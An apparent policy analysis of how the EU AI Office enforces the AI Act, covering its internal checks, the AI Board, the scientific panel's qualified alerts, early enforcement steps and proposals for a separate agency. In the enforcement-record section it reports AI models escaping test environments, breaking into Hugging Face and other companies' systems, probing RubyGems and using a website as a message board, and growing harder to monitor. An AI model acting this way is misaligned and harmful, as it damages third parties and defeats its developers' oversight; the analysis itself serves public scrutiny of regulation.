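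In its December 2025 slides, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts to supervise chatbots and platforms, while national authorities would have needed 117. It planned to fill 15 of its posts through redeployment. The other 38 match the 38 people whom the Associated Press reported the Office was adding in July 2026. If these are the same posts, the Commission requested them for the Office's new work on AI systems, so they may do little to relieve the engineers who test models. The Commission planned to pay for them from the Digital Europe Programme, so enforcement and promotion would still compete for the same budget.

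In its March 2026 position, Parliament also wanted the Office to promote innovation and competitiveness when enforcing the Act, according to Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law leaves this out, so a company cannot cite a duty in the Act to weigh competitiveness in every case, though it can still point to the Office's founding Decision.

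### What the Office could copy from other enforcers

The Commission's competition department, DG COMP, has more internal checks. Two hearing officers, who work outside the department and report to the competition commissioner, settle disputes over access to the file and run oral hearings. They also report to the College on whether the procedure was fair, and the Commission publishes their final reports.

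DG COMP strengthened its checks after EU judges annulled three of its merger prohibitions in 2002. It appointed a chief economist and began using peer review panels, in which officials from outside the case team look for weaknesses in the team's reasoning. DG COMP's organisation chart also shows separate units for case support and internal compliance.

The AI Office could introduce similar checks without a new law. For example, engineers from the Commission's Joint Research Centre could review a draft case against a model provider. But DG COMP designed its checks mainly to stop weak cases from going ahead, and a hearing officer has no role if there is no case. To catch excessive leniency, a panel would also have to review proposals that managers had rejected or left waiting for several months. Even then, the panel could not overrule the College. DG COMP had all its checks in place when von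 der Leyen reportedly delayed its fine against Google.

The European Data Protection Supervisor is already considering how to separate two roles of its own. It monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and, under the AI Act, also supervises the AI systems they use. In March 2026 it told members of Parliament that it was considering new rules of procedure to govern cooperation between these roles, including access to confidential information (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2026). Its problem is easier than the AI Office's because both of its roles involve supervision. The Commission could still adopt a similar rule for the Office and require a written record whenever an official from a promotional unit comments on a case. The Ombudsman and the auditors could then inspect those records.

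## How far can the AI Board and the scientific panel check the Office?

The AI Act provides for three bodies to advise the Commission on enforcement: the AI Board of member states, the scientific panel of independent experts, and an advisory forum of companies, researchers and civil society groups. None can make the AI Office open a case or stop it from dropping one. The scientific panel has the strongest tool, the qualified alert, because the Office must process it within two weeks. But the Office can close an alert without giving reasons. The Commission had not announced any alert by late November 2026.

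### The AI Board

Article 65 of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives each member state one representative on the Board, for a three-year term renewable once. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it is also the Board's secretariat, so it convenes meetings when the chair asks and prepares the agenda. A representative who wants to know why the Office has not tested a particular model has to raise the question at a meeting the Office organises, though a determined chair could still make room for it.

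One of the national representatives chairs the Board. Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, chaired the meeting of 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Members at the meeting endorsed new rules of procedure under which they will elect a chair for two years. Council presidencies last six months, so an elected chair will have more time to follow a slow case.

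The Board can issue opinions on its own initiative on anything relevant to the Act, including the enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but it could go ahead even if all 27 representatives objected, or decline an evaluation they all wanted. Under Article 88, a national AI authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs that help for its own work, but the article does not require the Commission to reply or set a deadline for a reply.

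The Digital Omnibus did not change this division of power. It gave the Board a new task, adopting recommendations on AI literacy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

Member states have more influence over general rules than over individual cases. The Commission must submit some implementing acts, including the procedure for evaluating models, to a committee of national officials, and it normally cannot adopt an act if a qualified majority of governments votes against it. Governments have no vote on how the Commission then applies the rules to a company.

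### Governments with AI companies of their own

The Board's members also have an interest in promoting AI. The 2023 dispute over foundation models suggested that some governments want to protect their AI developers, and several want a gigafactory. Article 65 requires representatives to have relevant competences and powers but not to be independent of their governments, so a member state can send an official from the ministry that promotes its AI industry. The Board's earlier rules of procedure, published by the European Commission, nevertheless call it an "independent advisory group".

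If the Office wants to evaluate a Mistral model, it has to consult a Board on which France has a seat, and Article 65 does not require the French representative to recuse themselves. The Act's confidentiality rules should prevent that representative from warning the company, and France has only one vote in 27. But a single government may have more influence if the Board works by consensus, as it did on a proposal about guidance, according to European Commission minutes. A government could then soften the Board's opinion about a company from its own country by objecting.

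All 27 governments also want more use of AI, and the Board's agendas reflect this. The European Commission says it reported on the first year of the AI Continent Action Plan at the March 2026 meeting, and that members discussed how to encourage companies to develop and use AI. The November meeting opened with remarks about the previous day's Apply AI Summit, and Snabe, the industrial AI envoy, presented his work. Members also discussed AI incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no case against a model provider.

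The Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026, or about once every three months, according to the European Commission. Two of those meetings were after the Office's powers over model providers began. The documents the Board has endorsed include guidance on how the AI Act fits with the EU's rules on medical devices. The Commission publishes the Board's agendas and minutes in its register of expert groups, so outsiders can at least check them for signs that the Office has consulted the Board about an evaluation.

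### Who chooses the scientific panel

The Commission chooses the members of the scientific panel, who may have to warn it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission consults the Board about the number of experts but not about their names. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three members if suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries.

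The Commission took applications for the scientific panel between June and September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Enforcement began two months later. The European Commission's membership list has 60 people, 49 of them nationals of EU countries, Iceland or Norway. The other 11 include two Americans, two Britons and one Chinese national. Most members work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair, but the Commission again decides the formal appointments.

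The scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned publicly for years about catastrophic risks from AI, so the selection does not suggest that the Commission wanted a quiet panel.

Panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must publish their interests and any relevant interests of close family members. The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally, so it does not clearly exclude staff of a research institute that a developer pays to test its models, though they would presumably have to declare the connection.

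These rules deal mainly with influence from companies, and the panel depends on the Commission in several other ways:

- The Commission can dismiss a member only for breaking the independence or confidentiality rules, but it does not need a reason to refuse a second term.
- The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, together provide the secretariat. The panel can adopt its rules of procedure only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement.
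- The panel has no budget of its own. The Commission reimburses travel from its departments' available funds and pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The rule on pay matters most for alerts. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but as the regulation is worded, they receive no pay for it. A professor could earn a fee for designing a benchmark the Office wants but would have to write an unwelcome alert unpaid.

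### From suspicion to alert

Article 90 allows the panel to issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions to be classified as having systemic risk.

The second ground would let the panel object if the Commission left a European model out of the stricter class but included an equally risky American one. But neither ground would let the panel issue an alert about an ordinary breach of the rules, such as a developer ignoring its copyright duties, unless the breach also created a risk at EU level.

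Panel members who suspect a risk may need a company's documents to confirm it. Only a member the Commission has appointed as rapporteur for a task can request them, and at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must agree. The Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give the panel its reasons if it refuses. It also reports regularly to the Board on these requests.

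If the Office agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors can see them. An alert needs the votes of a majority of the panel's members, or 31 out of 60, so at least 28 of the 31 supporters would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the documents. Not voting has the same effect as voting against the alert, unless the panel's procedures treat silence as consent.

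The alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.

If the panel sends an alert on 1 March 2027 about a European developer's model that seems unusually good at breaking into computer networks, the Office has until 15 March to deal with it. If the Office asks for more test results on 12 March and the panel supplies them on 2 April, the alert counts as complete only on 2 April, and the deadline moves to 16 April. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask for more information.

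By 16 April the Office must either act on the alert or close it. If it acts, it must first inform the Board, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. A request for information counts as action, so the Office could send the company a letter and do little else. If it closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons, inform the Board or tell the public.

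Under the Act, the Board is supposed to give opinions on qualified alerts, but the Office has to tell the Board about an alert only if it plans to act on it. The Board might therefore never hear of an alert that the Office closes without acting, unless the panel's chair mentions it.

### Could a reluctant Office ignore an alert?

Legally, a qualified alert is much weaker than an outside trigger that would force a reluctant enforcer to act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert "allows" the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model and request measures, but the Commission can do all of this without one. The alert adds a deadline. The table compares it with other ways of asking the Office to act.

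| Request to the Office | Deadline | Duty to explain a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream provider's complaint about a model | None | No general duty |
| National authority's request about a model | None | No |
| National authority's request about a chatbot or platform | Four months | Yes |
| Panel's request for a company's documents | Two weeks | Yes, to the panel |
| Qualified alert | Two weeks | No |

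Under the rules it wrote for the panel, the Commission must explain why it refuses the panel a document, but not why it dismisses the panel's warning about a dangerous model. It could correct this without a new law by amending its implementing regulation with the committee of national officials.

In practice, the Office would still find it hard to suppress an alert. At least 31 experts would know about it, and the Office could no longer say it had overlooked the problem. The alert would also leave a dated document, which the Ombudsman could ask to see. This is a real advantage over cases that officials never propose. If the Office closed a well-founded alert about a European model, several panel members might resign, and journalists would ask why.

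An alert is less certain to be made public. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation does not list alerts as something it must publish. An expert could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, since alerting the Office is one of the panel's tasks. The Commission could still withhold it to protect trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase broad enough to include protecting a favoured European developer. Secrecy can also be justified, because it would be dangerous to publish an alert that explained how a model helps people make a biological weapon.

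Panel members can also make a concern public through a hearing. If three of them ask for one, the chair may have the secretariat organise it to gather evidence for an alert, and the participants and conclusions must then be listed on the Commission's website. A hearing on AI-assisted hacking, for example, could draw attention to the problem without revealing a company's confidential documents.

### The advisory forum and the Lead Scientific Adviser

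The advisory forum is a weaker check. The Commission appoints its members, who must represent a balance of commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and three European standards bodies have permanent seats. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Article 67 allows the Board or the Commission to ask the forum for opinions, but does not mention opinions on the forum's own initiative.

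The AI Act Advisory Forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata as co-chairs. They also heard about the Office's enforcement work and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

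The Act's articles on EU governance and on enforcement against model providers do not mention the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, so they give the post no power over cases. The adviser can tell Sioli that a model needs testing, perhaps earlier and more frankly than the panel could, but has no formal way to take the matter to the Board if Sioli disagrees.

### What the panel has done so far

The panel's most visible work has concerned two American companies. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control. The agenda also covered self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor the newest models. Panel members then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

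The panel may have influenced what the Office asked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission also wanted information about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This was one of the subjects of the October meeting. But the panel could have helped in this way without the power to issue alerts.

The panel first met in person on 23 November. The Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. They discussed planned work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings mention no formal opinion or qualified alert. The panel could have issued an alert in secret, but this seems unlikely because it was still planning its first projects. Its known contribution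 to enforcement concerns incidents already in the news and companies the Office was willing to question, so the panel has not yet had to press the Office to take a case it would rather avoid.

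## What does the enforcement record show so far?

By early December 2026, four months after its powers over model providers began, the AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, and the Commission had warned that it could recall models. It had not announced a fine, formal proceedings or its own evaluation of a particular model. The record is too short, and the Commission publishes too little about it, to show enforcement bias. Concern for competitiveness has more clearly affected the rules themselves, since the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before they took effect.

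### The code of practice

The AI Act describes model providers' duties in general terms, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice to spell them out. Work began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups and wrote three drafts. They finished the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

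Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model providers had an unfair advantage. The providers attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for other people's.

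The workshops had a practical purpose, since only the developers know in detail how they test and secure their models. But the Office also needed the developers to sign. If they had all refused, it would have been an embarrassing failure for DG CONNECT, so its officials had a reason to accept weaker wording. A regulator that didn't also promote AI would have had much the same reason, because signing is voluntary. The complaint is therefore better evidence of industry influence than of a problem with the Office's double role.

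Most leading Western developers signed, with the notable exception of Meta, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

### A year of duties without fines

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Parliament and the Council wrote this delay into the Act, so the lack of fines in that year was not the Office's choice. They also gave providers until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply.

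Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Every provider has to publish a summary of the data it used to train its model, but by August 2026 many had still published only a sketchy one or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Just before the rules on models took effect, creative-industry bodies had raised concerns about how the EU was implementing them, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* reported.

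### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the burden on companies and make Europe more competitive.

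The final law delayed the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Commission's stated reason was that neither the standards nor the authorities were ready. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that only eight had done so by March 2026.

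The delays were real, and the Commission's original proposal fits its explanation because it tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and used the 2027 and 2028 dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. However, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, so it had an alternative to postponement. Missing standards explain why the Commission had to act, and competitiveness helps explain why it chose the option that companies had asked for.

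A study for Parliament's internal market committee found that the Commission's proposed changes tended to weaken the supervision of AI. Agence Europe covered the study in February 2026 in *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*.

The postponement of the high-risk rules is weaker evidence of how the AI Office treats companies, because national authorities will enforce most of those rules and the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on time. The Omnibus also widened the Office's powers and, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

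### The Hugging Face incident and the testing exemption

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

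The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definitions lead to the same result, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains. The duties fall on a "provider", defined as someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. If a company has never released a model, it arguably has no duty to assess that model's risks or to report what it did.

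The Commission has at least three ways around this problem, and a company could contest each of them:

- **Real-world testing.** The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models acted on real systems, but the company had meant to test them in isolation.
- **Internal use.** The Commission told MLex (2026) that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. A recital in the Act points the other way when the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a break-in at another company does affect them.
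- **A model already on sale.** European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI might reply that the version in the test was not the one it sold.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such models.

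The break-in happened about two weeks before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines under these rules. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so a fine would probably have to concern a failure that continued after that date, such as poor security or a missing report.

The gap also exists in US state law. According to Huxiu, developing a model is one of the triggers of Illinois's AI safety law, but the main disclosure duties there and in California still depend on deployment.

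### The first requests for information

The day after enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. He is to support both model testing and "innovation and adoption", so even the Office's scientific post combines supervision and promotion.

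The Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Virkkunen confirmed them to Euractiv two days later and described two groups of questions.

Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, including how they physically secure their infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

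The Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores the request will get a second one before it risks a fine, according to Euractiv.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. The Commission had left some providers out because it had been in "very close dialogue" with them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal talks, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. These two companies, which had the best-known incidents, may therefore have faced no formal questions in August.

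Informal dialogue can save time, because the Office doesn't have to ask for what it already knows. But a company can be fined for a false answer to a formal request, while the published rules set no such penalty for a misleading remark in an informal dialogue. Companies that can afford a policy team in Brussels can also keep up a dialogue more easily than small developers.

### The recall warning and the missing reports

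On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's models. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reports. Four days earlier MLex had quoted Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, as saying that the Office could at most impose fines, not restrict models. Article 93 of the Act supports Regnier, but a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online.

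Regnier described a power but did not announce a case. Around the same time, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two of the strongest American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and its access to the models does not amount to a formal evaluation under the Act.

The next dispute was about incident reports. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Office, but independent researchers revealed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems activity, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

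Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not.

Providers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may have adopted a narrow reading. The Office could test that reading in a formal case, which would also clarify what other developers have to report, but it has not announced one.

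### From October to December

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. "Investigating" does not necessarily mean a formal case, since the only known formal steps are the requests for information that the scientific panel contributed to.

According to *Politico*, as cited in Uuk's newsletter, Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite Washington's opposition to international regulation, and argued that regulation creates the trust that innovation needs. The newsletter also summarises a *New York Times* article that describes von der Leyen and her commissioners as undecided about stricter regulation, because it could be costly if other countries did not follow.

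### What Voss and Benifei criticised

Axel Voss is a German Christian Democrat from von der Leyen's own party, so his criticism is harder to attribute to opposition politics. After the summer's incidents he said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. In August he had told Bertuzzi that the Office lacked capacity and should follow the priorities of the teams that regulate online platforms rather than waste its energy on "niche concerns".

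By contrast, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who later became co-chair of the advisory forum, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover fundamental rights as well as hacking and loss of control. The Office probably has too few staff to satisfy both of them.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a corporate blog post". He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

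The Commission disputes this account. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public, but did not say how long before. If the statement is right, Benifei was wrong about the order of events, but the Commission still depended on the companies to tell it. The RubyGems case supports his broader point because the company involved made no formal report.

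Both men also want victims to be able to claim compensation. In a debate on 22 October, lawmakers criticised the Commission for withdrawing its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue when AI harms them. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the directive but the member states were reluctant, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive covered part of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Benifei objects that a fine punishes the company without compensating anyone.

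In the same debate, Voss called for international inspections and mandatory testing before AI systems go on the market. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped negotiate the Omnibus, accused the Greens and Socialists of demanding more rules while European developers fall behind. Parliament is thus pressing the Commission both for and against more regulation.

### Is four months slow?

The Commission's two other recent digital laws offer a rough comparison. The table shows when the Commission could first enforce them against the largest companies.

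| Law | Enforceable from | First formal proceedings | First fine for breaking the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act | Late August 2023 | 18 December 2023 | December 2025 |
| Digital Markets Act | 7 March 2024 | 25 March 2024 | April 2025 |
| AI Act, rules on models | 2 August 2026 | None announced by early December 2026 | None announced |

The Commission took just under four months to open its first case under the Digital Services Act. At that pace, the AI Office would have opened one in late November 2026, so it is only slightly behind. It is far behind the pace set under the Digital Markets Act, when the Commission opened cases after 18 days. But that law sets fairly specific rules for a short list of named companies, while an AI case may require officials to judge whether a safety test was good enough.

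The lack of a fine so far means very little, because the first fine took 13 months under one earlier law and more than two years under the other. If the Office has not opened a case by the summer of 2027, the argument that it has only just started will be much weaker.

### Five explanations for a soft start

DG CONNECT's wish to promote European AI is one possible reason for restraint. The others are pressure from the United States, too few staff, gaps in the law and the normal slowness of a new regulator. These explanations can all be partly true, but each would leave different evidence.

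| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | Managers reject or delay more proposals to test European models than equally risky foreign ones | No known example |
| Trade pressure | Finished cases against American companies stall with the commissioner or the College, especially during trade talks | No known AI case; the recall warning concerned American companies |
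| Too few staff | Cases move slowly whatever the provider's nationality, and speed up as new staff arrive in 2027 | About 40 people in AI Safety |
| Gaps in the law | The Office acts quickly on released models and slowly on models in testing | Copyright requests after three weeks; no decision on the escapes |
| First months | The Office opens its first cases by mid-2027 | Pace close to that of the Digital Services Act |

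Gaps in the law best explain why the Hugging Face case has been slow. They do not explain why the Office has opened no case about missing training-data summaries, since the duty to provide them clearly applies to released models. Staff shortages or ordinary procedure could explain the lack of a case, because the Office asked for information in August and needed time to read the answers.

Trade pressure could plausibly weaken enforcement. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal member of Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had with the Digital Markets Act. Regnier's warning suggests that the Commission is at least willing to criticise American developers in public. But a warning is much easier to issue than a recall, so the real test will come when officials have a decision ready for the College.

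If the Office's role in promoting AI investment influenced its enforcement, the effect would appear mainly in evaluation proposals that never left the Office. Yearly totals of proposed, approved and completed evaluations, broken down by the provider's home region, could reveal a pattern without naming any company.

### Have European and foreign providers been treated differently?

There is no good evidence on whether the Commission treats American and European developers differently. The two companies it has discussed most openly are American, but they also had the most serious known incidents. A fair comparison would need a European developer with a similar incident, and none is known.

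The August 2026 requests would allow a better comparison if the Commission published the recipients' names. Euractiv asked Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

As an invented example, suppose 10 European and 30 non-European providers had failed to publish a training-data summary. If the Office wrote to 9 of the European providers and 27 of the others, it contacted 90% of each group. If it wrote to only 4 and 28, it contacted 40% of the European providers and 93% of the others, and that difference would need an explanation.

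The answer might be innocent, because the Office left out providers with which it was already in close dialogue. European companies could have received fewer letters simply by talking to it more. An auditor would therefore also need to know which companies were in dialogue, when the talks began and whether the missing summaries appeared afterwards. It would be the first real sign of favouritism if European developers stayed in dialogue for a year without publishing their summaries, while American or Chinese developers that also lacked summaries received formal requests within weeks.

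## Who wants a separate agency, and what have they proposed?

Support for a separate agency comes mostly from policy experts and from Greens/EFA, the group of Green and regionalist members in the European Parliament. Other critics of the AI Office have mostly asked for more staff, more openness about lobbying or better coordination between regulators. Zenner and Koomen have published the most detailed plan, which would move enforcement of the rules on AI models to a new agency after 2027 but let the Commission keep deciding which models count as having systemic risk.

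| Who | Separate agency | More staff | More transparency or scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament as an institution | Wanted an independent AI office in 2023; no later request known | Yes, in March 2026 | Yes, through an AI observatory of its own |
| Greens/EFA | Yes, for the largest digital companies | No specific request known | Some members joined a question about lobbying |
| Thirteen "D9+" governments | No joint request | No joint request | No; they asked for better coordination |
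| Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl | No request known | No request known | Yes, on companies' access to the drafting of the code of practice |

### Parliament, its groups and its members

The European Parliament's texts since 2023 have mostly dealt with other reforms. *Institutional aspects of the Report on the future of European Competitiveness* (2025) called for a leaner, reorganised Commission and a stronger ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Parliament's request directly concerning the AI Office, made in March 2026, was for adequate resources.

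Shortly before the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, Greens/EFA called for an "independent Digital Enforcement Agency" in a press release titled *Digital Omnibus*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the group, suggested that creating a single agency for the largest companies would be a better way to simplify the rules than rewriting them. The group did not describe the agency's board, budget or powers, or say what would happen to the AI Office.

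Members of other groups made narrower requests at the time. Liberals urged the Commission not to weaken supervision of the riskiest AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan*. Leïla Chaibi, a French member of The Left, planned to submit a written question with about 30 colleagues on how far American technology lobbyists had influenced the Omnibus. When Voss and Benifei criticised AI enforcement in 2026, they complained about the Office's capacity and use of its powers, not its place in the Commission.

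### What thirteen governments discussed in Lisbon

Portugal put the potential role of a single EU digital regulator on the draft agenda for a D9+ meeting in Lisbon on 16 and 17 October 2025, according to *EU single digital regulator on agenda at meeting of 13 European ministers* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The D9+ is an informal group of 13 digitally advanced member states, including Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

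In the *Lisbon Declaration* (2025), the D9+ ministers called for stronger coordination between regulators, simpler rules and coordinated investment in AI. The declaration does not request an agency or mention the AI Office.

Chronicle.lu (2025) reported that some participants pointed instead to the example of a single national digital regulator. Such a regulator would change nothing for AI models, because only the Commission can enforce the rules for them. Luxembourg's minister, Elisabeth Margue, told the meeting that governments should concentrate on enforcing the digital laws they already had.

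Portugal next told other governments that it was reviewing how to fund its own national regulator's new tasks, according to the Council of the EU's *Funding model of the national regulatory authority considering expanded digital responsibilities* (2025). The D9+ group met again in June 2026 and discussed competitiveness and the protection of minors online, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the D9+ Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

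The 13 D9+ governments could not create an agency by themselves, even if they all wanted one. An ordinary EU law needs the support of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population, and the D9+ does not include Germany, France or Italy.

### Civil society groups

In February 2026, 29 civil society organisations wrote to EU policymakers about the power of a few large technology companies and the "urgent need to enforce digital laws". Forbrukerrådet (2026), Norway's consumer council, published the letter. Three months later, more than 30 groups protested against the delay of the Google fine, which they saw as giving in to American pressure, according to Zenner and Koomen. People who want stricter or less political enforcement may well support a separate agency, but these protests did not set out a plan for one.

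Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which criticised how the code of practice was drawn up, do not appear to have published a plan for a separate AI enforcer. The same seems true of EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, and of two AI policy organisations, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and The Future Society.

### Other proposals since 2024

The idea of a European digital regulator is much older than the AI Act. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) traces it to the 1994 Bangemann report on the information society. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, proposed one again in an April 2024 report on the single market.

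The table lists other ideas from that period, most of which Zenner and Koomen compare in their paper. The right-hand column shows only how each would affect AI enforcement.

| Proposal | Would it take over AI enforcement? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task force of senior officials from several Commission departments (Johnny Ryan and others, November 2024) | No, it would coordinate existing teams | The same commissioners would stay in charge |
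| Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, a forum for regulators (European Data Protection Supervisor, January 2025) | No, it would produce joint guidance | It could not decide a case |
| Independent competition authority (Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French liberal member of Parliament, February 2025) | No | The AI Office would stay where it is |
| Agency for AI, data and platform laws (Zenner and others, May 2025) | Yes, with the power to ban some companies permanently | Bans on companies acting for a foreign adversary would draw it into foreign policy |
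| Independent digital authority (Mariniello, September 2025) | Not at present, according to his 2026 brief | DG CONNECT would keep its double role for now |

Some Commission officials have also suggested a digital ministry in every member state, with a coordination unit in the Commission's Secretariat-General. Governments would have to reorganise, and the unit would still have no enforcement powers.

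### Zenner and Koomen's first step: a forum in 2027

Zenner runs Voss's office and advises him on digital policy. He and Koomen, an independent analyst, wrote their September 2026 plan in a personal capacity, so it represents neither Voss's position nor Parliament's.

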